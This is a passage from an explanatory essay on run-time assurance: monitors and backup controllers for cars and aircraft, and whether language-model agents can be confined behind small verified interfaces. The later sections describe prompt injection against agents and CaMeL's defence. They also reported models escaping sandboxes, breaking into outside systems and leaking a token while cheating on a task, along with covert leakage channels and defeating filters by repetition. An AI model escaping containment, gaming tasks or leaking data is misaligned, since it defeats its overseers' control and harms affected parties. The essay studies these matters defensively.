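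The general name for this approach is run-time assurance. At fixed intervals, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if the learned controller did the worst it could before the next check. If not, the switch hands control to the backup. The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller commands, and Rushby sets the same condition for a kernel.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not match the learned controller's abilities. A learned driver might merge, overtake and edge around parked cars while its backup only brakes in lane. Because the backup does so little, it is practical to verify.

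In the original design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, let the system return control to the neural network and retrain the network while it is in use. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

Proving the backup safe can be difficult too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. Before accepting a command, such a system can simulate the path the backup would take from the state the command would lead to. If the path is safe, the system accepts the command and stores the path. Otherwise it follows the last safe path it stored. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, but the certified core must include the simulation and the program that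 checks the path.

### When must a car's monitor intervene?

Suppose a car travels at *v* = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks every *t* = 0.1 s, the learned controller can accelerate by at most *a* = 3 m/s², and the backup brakes at *b* = 5 m/s². The monitor must intervene if the distance to the obstacle is no more than

*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms, 2.0 + 0.015 m, give the distance the car may cover before the next check. By then its speed could be 20.3 m/s, and braking from that speed takes 20.3² ÷ 10 = 41.2 m. The total is about 43.2 m.

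Braking from 20 m/s takes 40 m, but a monitor that used this figure would act too late. If the obstacle were 40.1 m away, the monitor would let the controller continue. One check later, the car could be 38.1 m away and need 41.2 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s.

The distance grows once engineers allow for sensor errors, moving obstacles and poor grip:

| Added assumption | Distance at which the monitor must intervene |
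|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Distance reading up to 2 m too long | 45.2 m |
| Speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too low | 45.3 m |
| Both sensor errors | 47.3 m |
| Pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s | 49.5 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 3 m/s² | 70.7 m |
| Oncoming car at 10 m/s that does not brake | 84.8 m |
| Oncoming car and both sensor errors | 89.9 m |

The oncoming car adds so much because it covers 41.6 m in the 4.16 s that the monitored car needs to stop.

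Cautious assumptions also cause unnecessary interventions. Drivers at 20 m/s often stay 30 m behind the car ahead, a gap of 1.5 seconds. A monitor that allowed for the car ahead stopping instantly would brake constantly in such traffic. If engineers assume that the car ahead cannot brake harder than 8 m/s², that car needs at least 25 m to stop, and the required gap falls to 18.2 m. But the assumption fails if the car ahead hits a stopped lorry.

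### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Engineers also cannot work out how much a monitor reduces risk by multiplying its failure rate by the controller's, because both may fail in the same difficult situations. Suppose 1 percent of demands (situations in which the system must act) occur in fog, and the controller and monitor each fail on 10 percent of those demands and on no others. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. But even if the two fail independently within the fog, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 1 in 10,000.

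In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby published a way round this for a complex channel paired with one simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning that it might never fail at all. Let *p* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *p* × *q*

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the two can never fail together.
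2. Its developers either left a fault in it or did not, and that fact stays the same from one demand to the next. It therefore does not make the complex channel more or less likely to fail on any particular demand.
3. The probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect is therefore *p* × *q*.
4. The true risk may be lower, because an imperfect channel can still work on a given demand.

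If a learned controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and engineers put the probability of a fault in the monitor at 1 percent, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

The result holds only if the tests that produced *p* resemble the demands met in service and "perfect" means that the monitor prevents the harm. A monitor that correctly implements a wrong requirement is therefore imperfect. Nobody can measure *q* by testing, so engineers estimate it by judgement, supported by proof, review and the simplicity of the design.

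The judgements about *p* and *q* must also be independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same misunderstanding undermines both, engineers have to add that probability to the bound, which rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. If the monitor contains a fault, every vehicle in the fleet has the same one. The bound also leaves out unnecessary interventions, which engineers must analyse separately.

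Even a low combined failure rate can leave a substantial risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a self-driving car whose driving policy and monitor together fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous situations. In the worst case modelled, the probability of an accident exceeds 3 percent after 9,100 hours.

### What the trials measured

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at Toyota's Woven Planet ran the fullest road test, described in *SafetyNet*. They trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving to plan a car's path. A rule-based fallback layer checked each path for collisions, traffic violations and manoeuvres beyond the car's physical limits. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar acceptable path from a set that included keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance and making an emergency stop.

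In simulation, the team counted events per 1,000 miles with and without the layer:

| Event | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, including passes closer than 5 cm | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer kept collisions low even with networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. This supports the idea that safety can depend more on the checker than on the quality of what it checks. But the system still collided about once every 217 simulated miles. In one simulated failure, the network steered close to the lane boundary just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the layer's path did not keep a comfortable distance from that vehicle.

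The car then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers aboard, and the fallback layer was in control for 7.9 percent of the time. That distance is too short to confirm the simulated collision rate, at which only 0.7 collisions would be expected in 150 miles. Vitelli and colleagues do not report how many of the takeovers were unnecessary, but the increase in slow driving gives a rough idea of how much the fallback layer hindered the car. In simulation, there were 63 more slow-driving events and 87 fewer collisions per 1,000 miles.

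A rule-based shield helped a learned flight policy less in *Aero-VPA* (2026). On one mission, the policy alone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts, and with the shield it succeeded in 20 of 36. Across all missions, the shield nudged the aircraft about twice per mission and made it back off about once.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor at higher speed, on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, it blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

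command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup

The computer repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and measures how close the simulated path comes to any limit. Far from a limit, *λ* is almost 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the region from which the backup can still recover the aircraft, *λ* is 1.

The pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The monitor kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It also kept the commanded load factor, the g-force on the pilot, between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load factor overshot these limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. Setting the monitor's limits inside the true limits would allow for this overshoot.

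These flights show that the monitor can resist hostile commands, but it supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar monitor with a neural network flying the aircraft, but only in simulation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a planned flight test of a neural-network controller in which the first monitor is backed up by a second monitor for the aircraft's flight limits and by a human safety pilot.

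In a trial on a full-size electric car, reported in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor. The monitor intervened 99 percent of the time near the edge of the safe region and 15 percent of the time where the safety margin was largest. Some of the interventions at the largest margin were probably unnecessary, although the driver was trying to cause trouble.

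A vehicle may stay safe and still fail to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in randomised tests that monitoring the vehicle's immediate safety did not ensure that it carried out its mission correctly when higher-level software gave faulty commands.

### Standards for aircraft

The American standards body ASTM publishes a standard for this design, F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. Its appended examples include a machine-learning autopilot. According to the scope published by AI Standards Hub, the run-time assurance components must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment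 dictates. The cost of assurance therefore moves to the monitor, switch and backup.

European rules for machine learning in aviation are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe how people and machines divide work, not assurance. The proposal defers reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

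In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI, where the person may be remote or absent. A learned controller that flies alone behind a monitor is an example of Level 3. The comment period closed on 12 August. EASA's (2026) paper for a September conference still describes both documents as proposals.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only below Levels A and B, the two most critical, and only if they are trained offline on labelled examples. The policy also doesn't allow a learned component a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. This appears to rule out, for now, some of the credit designers hope to get for adding a monitor.

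American practice has been similar. Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is only Level D, and the network was given no reduction in requirements for being just one part of the software.

The joint European and American standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, will at first cover only Levels C and D. Its committee had scheduled publication for mid-2026, but EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report from June 2026, examined run-time assurance and still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

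### When the monitor needs learned perception

The F-16's monitor needed measurements such as altitude and load factor, which conventional instruments supply. The car's monitor needs the distance to an obstacle, and a computer often has to find the obstacle in camera or laser data first. Engineers usually use machine learning for this, so the certified core again contains a learned component.

The SafetyNet car had this weakness. Its fallback layer checked for collisions using the car's own perception system and predictions of where other road users would go. The learned planner used the same perception. If that system missed a pedestrian, the planner could propose driving on and the fallback layer would approve. Littlewood and Rushby's bound would then need another term, *r*, for the probability that perception hides the danger from both:

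P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *r* + *p* × *q*

If *p* × *q* is 1 in 100,000 and *r* is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 1,000, even if the monitor's own code is perfect.

Training another network to detect perception failures only partly solves the problem. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) studied a simulated aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway. A failure detector could switch the aircraft to steering by GPS, which made failures less likely. But yellow lines on one runway caused the camera system to fail, and the detector predicted these failures poorly because its training data included no runways with such lines.

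The monitor's safety rule can be learned as well. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter kept a real car on an oval track while a human driver tried to race. It cut the motor torque before turns and otherwise largely followed the driver. Even if such a filter works well on the track, its developers still have to show that the learned rule is correct.

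For a catastrophic hazard, the elevation rule would assign Level A to learned perception in the monitor. EASA does not initially accept machine learning at that level, and the first edition of ED-324 will not cover it. Designers can avoid learned perception in the monitor by restricting how the vehicle operates so that simple sensors are enough. The car in the braking example needs 3.3 m to stop from 5 m/s, compared with 43.2 m from 20 m/s. A monitor on a slow shuttle could stop for any solid object that a laser scanner detects within that shorter distance. It would not need to identify the object, so it would sometimes stop for a harmless cardboard box. At 20 m/s, the same rule would also make the car brake for signs and parked vehicles beside a bend.

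## Can the hazards of general-purpose AI be confined behind a small assured interface?

A monitor for a car can be small because engineers can describe a collision by distances and speeds. The hazards of the language models behind products such as ChatGPT can't be described so simply, because the models answer questions on almost any subject and developers also run them as agents that use tools to edit files, write programs and send messages. Nobody can check everything such a model might do, so some researchers would treat it as DARPA's teams treated Linux, leaving it unassured and verifying a small interface that all its actions must pass through.

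### The argument for confinement

The argument needs three premises:

1. The model can affect the world only through the interface.
2. The interface is small enough for engineers to verify.
3. Engineers can write rules that separate harmful actions from harmless ones at the interface.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make an ambitious version of this case in *Provably safe systems*. They write that an advanced AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, which is close to the first premise. For the second premise, they rely on the fact that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check.

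Suppose a drone must never fly over an airport. The AI that plans the route also supplies a proof that the route stays outside the airport's boundary. A small checker in the drone's hardware verifies the proof, and the motors start only if it is valid. Even a planner far more capable than the people who built the checker cannot prove something false.

The idea extends proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it will follow stated rules when run, so the user does not have to trust its author. Tegmark and Omohundro would build such proof checks into drones, laboratory machines and the processors that run AI.

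Part of their forecast has come true. In 2023 they conceded that AI could not yet do everything the plan required, but AI agents have since written large proofs such as the one for Signal's library. Agents have also found faults in proof checkers. This matters because under the plan, a false proof that passed the checker would open the gate.

### Writing down what counts as harm

The third premise is harder to satisfy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

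Suppose, for illustration, that an AI controls a water heater:

- The world model says that full power warms the tank by at most 0.5 °C per minute.
- The specification says that the water must never exceed 60 °C.
- The verifier checks each request against both.

The verifier's calculation does not depend on how the AI works. With the tank at 58 °C, the verifier rejects a request for five minutes of full power because the tank could reach 58 + 5 × 0.5 = 60.5 °C. It accepts three minutes, which gives at most 59.5 °C.

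If the specification were instead "the AI must not harm anyone", the verifier would need definitions of harm and of causing it, and a model of who will use the water and how. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, but they point to theoretical proposals and note that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them. A learned specification, however, would put a learned component back into the certified core, as learned perception does in a car's monitor.

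The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible. A heater has few such effects, but for an agent that sends email, they include whatever the recipients do next.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the alternative, testing, is worse. They point out that developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The bridge comparison supports their argument where a good theory exists. Engineers can calculate loads and the strength of steel, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people will act on what they read.

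Critics had raised related doubts before either paper appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. It also quotes the view that nobody can prove anything significant about an extremely complex system.

The second objection does not apply to confinement, because the proof covers the gate, not the AI behind it. The seL4 proof holds however complex the programs running above the kernel are. Goertzel's objection does apply, since it concerns the world model, but that model is unlikely to fail because of a revision of physics. The cache fault in verified versions of seL4 came from an ordinary wrong assumption about hardware.

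### A policy interpreter around an agent

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, enforces narrower rules that don't require a model of the whole world. It addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the agenda in her notes to everyone attending Friday's meeting. Someone has planted an instruction in the notes for the agent to send her contracts to an outside address.

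1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a plan as a short program. The plan is to read the notes, extract the agenda, look up the attendees and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may receive it.
3. A second language model, which has no tools, extracts the agenda from the notes. The planted sentence can affect the text it returns but cannot add a step to the plan.
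4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who can already open it.

The interpreter treats the language models as black boxes, so its checks do not depend on the models behaving well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a separate paper on using the system in companies, contrasts CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. If the sandbox permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still make the program send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL checks where the data in that message came from.

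The certified core includes the interpreter, the policies and the code that assigns labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies a weakness in this core. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python that still has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, such as using errors to control what runs next. A plan that stops with an error only when a private document contains a certain word would reveal whether the word is there, even if it never sent the text. The paper recommends a smaller language with simple conditions and loops that always end. That would bring the interpreter closer to Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

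Some requests also do not suit a plan written in advance. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the email has to determine the steps, and CaMeL's separation between the request and the data no longer protects her. Even in the meeting example, the planted text could change the time on the agenda, and the policy would let the wrong time through, much as Qantas 72's computers accepted false readings over an intended connection.

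### Four hazards and two conditions

Rushby's conditions for a kernel help sort an agent's hazards by whether a small assured interface can confine them. To confine a hazard, the interface must enforce a rule that holds whatever the model does, and it must control everything the rule refers to.

| Hazard | A rule that would prevent it | What the rule refers to | Does the interface control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
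| Deleting files | No file outside one folder changes | Stored files | Yes |
| Sending data out | Data from private files goes only to listed addresses | Outgoing data and its origin | Yes, if it covers every route and tracks origins |
| Advice that helps a dangerous project | No reply gives a would-be attacker significant help | The reader's knowledge, resources and intentions | No |
| Persuasion | No reply manipulates the reader | The reader's beliefs and why they change | No |

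File deletion is the easiest hazard to confine. Once the operating system restricts the agent to one folder, no output from the model can affect the rest of the disk. The agent may still delete something the user needs inside that folder, and no simple rule identifies such files. But the interface can keep every earlier version for 30 days, so the user can restore a deleted file without the interface having to identify which files are important.

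Rules about outgoing data need more care. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a model, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, published a researcher's access token (a form of password) in a public code repository. A rule that checked only whether the model could write to the repository would have allowed this, but a rule based on the data's origin could have stopped it if the token had been labeled.

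Even then, an agent can leak small amounts of information. Suppose it may propose one of eight meeting times to an outsider. Each choice can carry three bits, since 2³ = 8, so the agent could leak a 256-bit secret key in 86 messages. The interface can limit the number of messages, but the user then can't use the agent for as much scheduling.

Dangerous advice is hard to confine this way because the interface controls only the characters it displays, and the same paragraph of chemistry may help one person pass an examination and another hurt people. Developers can add a filter that judges the meaning of each reply, but the filter is usually another learned model. Unlike a file permission, which works the same way on every attempt, such a filter can fail if someone keeps trying. If it misses 1 percent of harmful replies and the misses are independent, a person who tries 300 times has a 95 percent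 chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining several models to detect malicious inputs. If two filters each miss 1 percent of these inputs and fail independently, together they miss 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through falls to about 3 percent. But both filters may fail on the same difficult cases, as the controller and monitor may in fog.

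Tegmark and Omohundro would instead move the gate to the equipment. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety at each stage, so that the design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drone would not work without one. The AI's advice would then matter less because the equipment would not act on it.

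This is a serious answer when a dangerous project depends on a few specialised machines. But every manufacturer would have to take part, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the plan needs global industry standards. A DNA machine would also need a specification of which sequences are safe for people, so someone would still have to define harm, though only for DNA sequences. The plan would not check projects that use only ordinary equipment.

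### Persuasion through permitted text

AI can persuade people through text alone, without controlling any other machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive it is in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and who chose the topics.

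| AI's opponents | AI's lead (percentage points of agreement) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI held to human length and speed | 0.0 |

In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

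The last row of the table matters most for an interface, which completely controls the length and speed of replies. AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to a similar length and pace, its lead over the debaters disappeared. A small verified component could enforce this limit on any model.

However, the limit removes only part of the effect. Unrestricted AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with a neutral chat, and restricted AI still moved them by nearly 10. A restricted model is as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it can hold many conversations at once. The limit would also make the model impractical for most other uses, since a user who wants a report or a program will not wait a minute and a half for every 50 words.

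The interface also cannot simply remove whatever makes the text persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly by supplying facts and evidence, which users also want from it. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar evidence in their own data. Their participants gave ratings straight after the conversation, so the lasting change in their views may be smaller. The studies also measured persuasion in general, which can do good or harm depending on whether the claims are true and what the persuader wants.

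Persuasion can weaken the other rules too. Designers often add a step requiring a person to approve risky actions, such as sending a private file to a new address. That person becomes part of the trusted computing base. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with harmful aims could influence the people who audit them.

### What happened when OpenAI relied on a sandbox

OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of failed containment. In July 2026 its models exploited a software flaw to leave a sandbox, reached the internet and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, explains that the models had run without the usual safeguards because OpenAI intended to confine them. Partitioning cuts costs in the same way, by requiring less assurance for whatever sits inside the barrier. Once the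 barrier failed, neither confinement nor the usual safeguards restrained the models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the response. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, including those for other software that processes model output and that a model might compromise. It designed the network so that breaking one component would not by itself open a route to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The company said the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

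On 20 September another research model escaped containment. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes its limited internet access to a configuration error. The model used this access to consult an outside chatbot on a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

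OpenAI's engineers then used their own AI agents to attack the containment. After the July incident they had kept only a few connections open, for measurements, logs and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training, with its most advanced models kept offline.

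The two escapes have different implications for confinement. A proof like seL4's targets software flaws like the one in July. It would not have prevented a configuration error, since even a verified kernel enforces whatever configuration it receives. The agents' findings undermine the assumption that a short list of connections is a small interface, because each connection leads to a service with its own code. However, defenders now have a cheap way to look for routes through those services before a model in training uses them.

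In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. The research stage relies most on sandboxes, while the later stages add tests of the model's behaviour and protection against misuse. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that, under the new rules, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

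OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out such stops. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system fails. OpenAI can choose this response because stopping a training run is safe.

The 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to intervene. Software can act at once when a model reaches the internet, because that is a fact about the network. Other warning signs depend on what the model is trying to do. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, such activity should trigger an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work. If those targets still apply, a model could act for an hour before the stop begins.

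Judging behaviour also takes more computing power than blocking access. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Partitioning on the Dutch helicopter device took far less. The systems are too different to compare closely, but the partitions never had to interpret what the programs were doing.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats structured, evidence-based safety arguments as an aspiration and says that each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

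### Why useful agents need wider interfaces

Keeping a model offline is practical during training, but OpenAI notes in its October account that its research settings differ from the settings where customers use released models. A customer may want an agent to answer email, book travel or repair a website, and each task needs access that the strictest interface would deny. Even in its research clusters, OpenAI "fairly quickly" restored a limited way for models to run code after the July shutdown.

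Each kind of access makes an agent more useful and changes what a small interface can still promise:

| Access | What the user gains | What the interface can still guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | Answers and drafts | The model changes no file and contacts nobody directly |
| Reading chosen files | Answers about the user's own documents | Other files stay private |
| Writing to one folder | Finished edits | The rest of the disk stays unchanged |
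| Running code offline | Tests and data analysis | Effects stay inside the sandbox, if it holds |
| Messaging a fixed list of people | Correspondence | Nobody else receives a message directly |
| Open internet access | Research and purchases | Limits on money, time and use of passwords |

The number of rules also grows quickly as sources and destinations are added. If an agent can read from three sources and send to four destinations, someone must decide whether to allow each of 3 × 4 = 12 possible data flows. With 20 sources and 15 destinations, there are 300. To save effort, an administrator may allow whole groups of flows or have the user approve each unusual one, and users who see many such requests may stop reading them. The policy can become too long to review even if the interpreter that enforces it remains small and correct.

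Some valuable work needs only a narrow interface. When AI agents prove that a program meets its specification, the only output that matters is the proof, which a checker can accept or reject without interpreting anything else the agents wrote. People still have to trust the specification, as with the Signal proofs. A user who asks for medical advice or a political briefing has no such checker, because the content that makes the answer useful is also what could mislead them.
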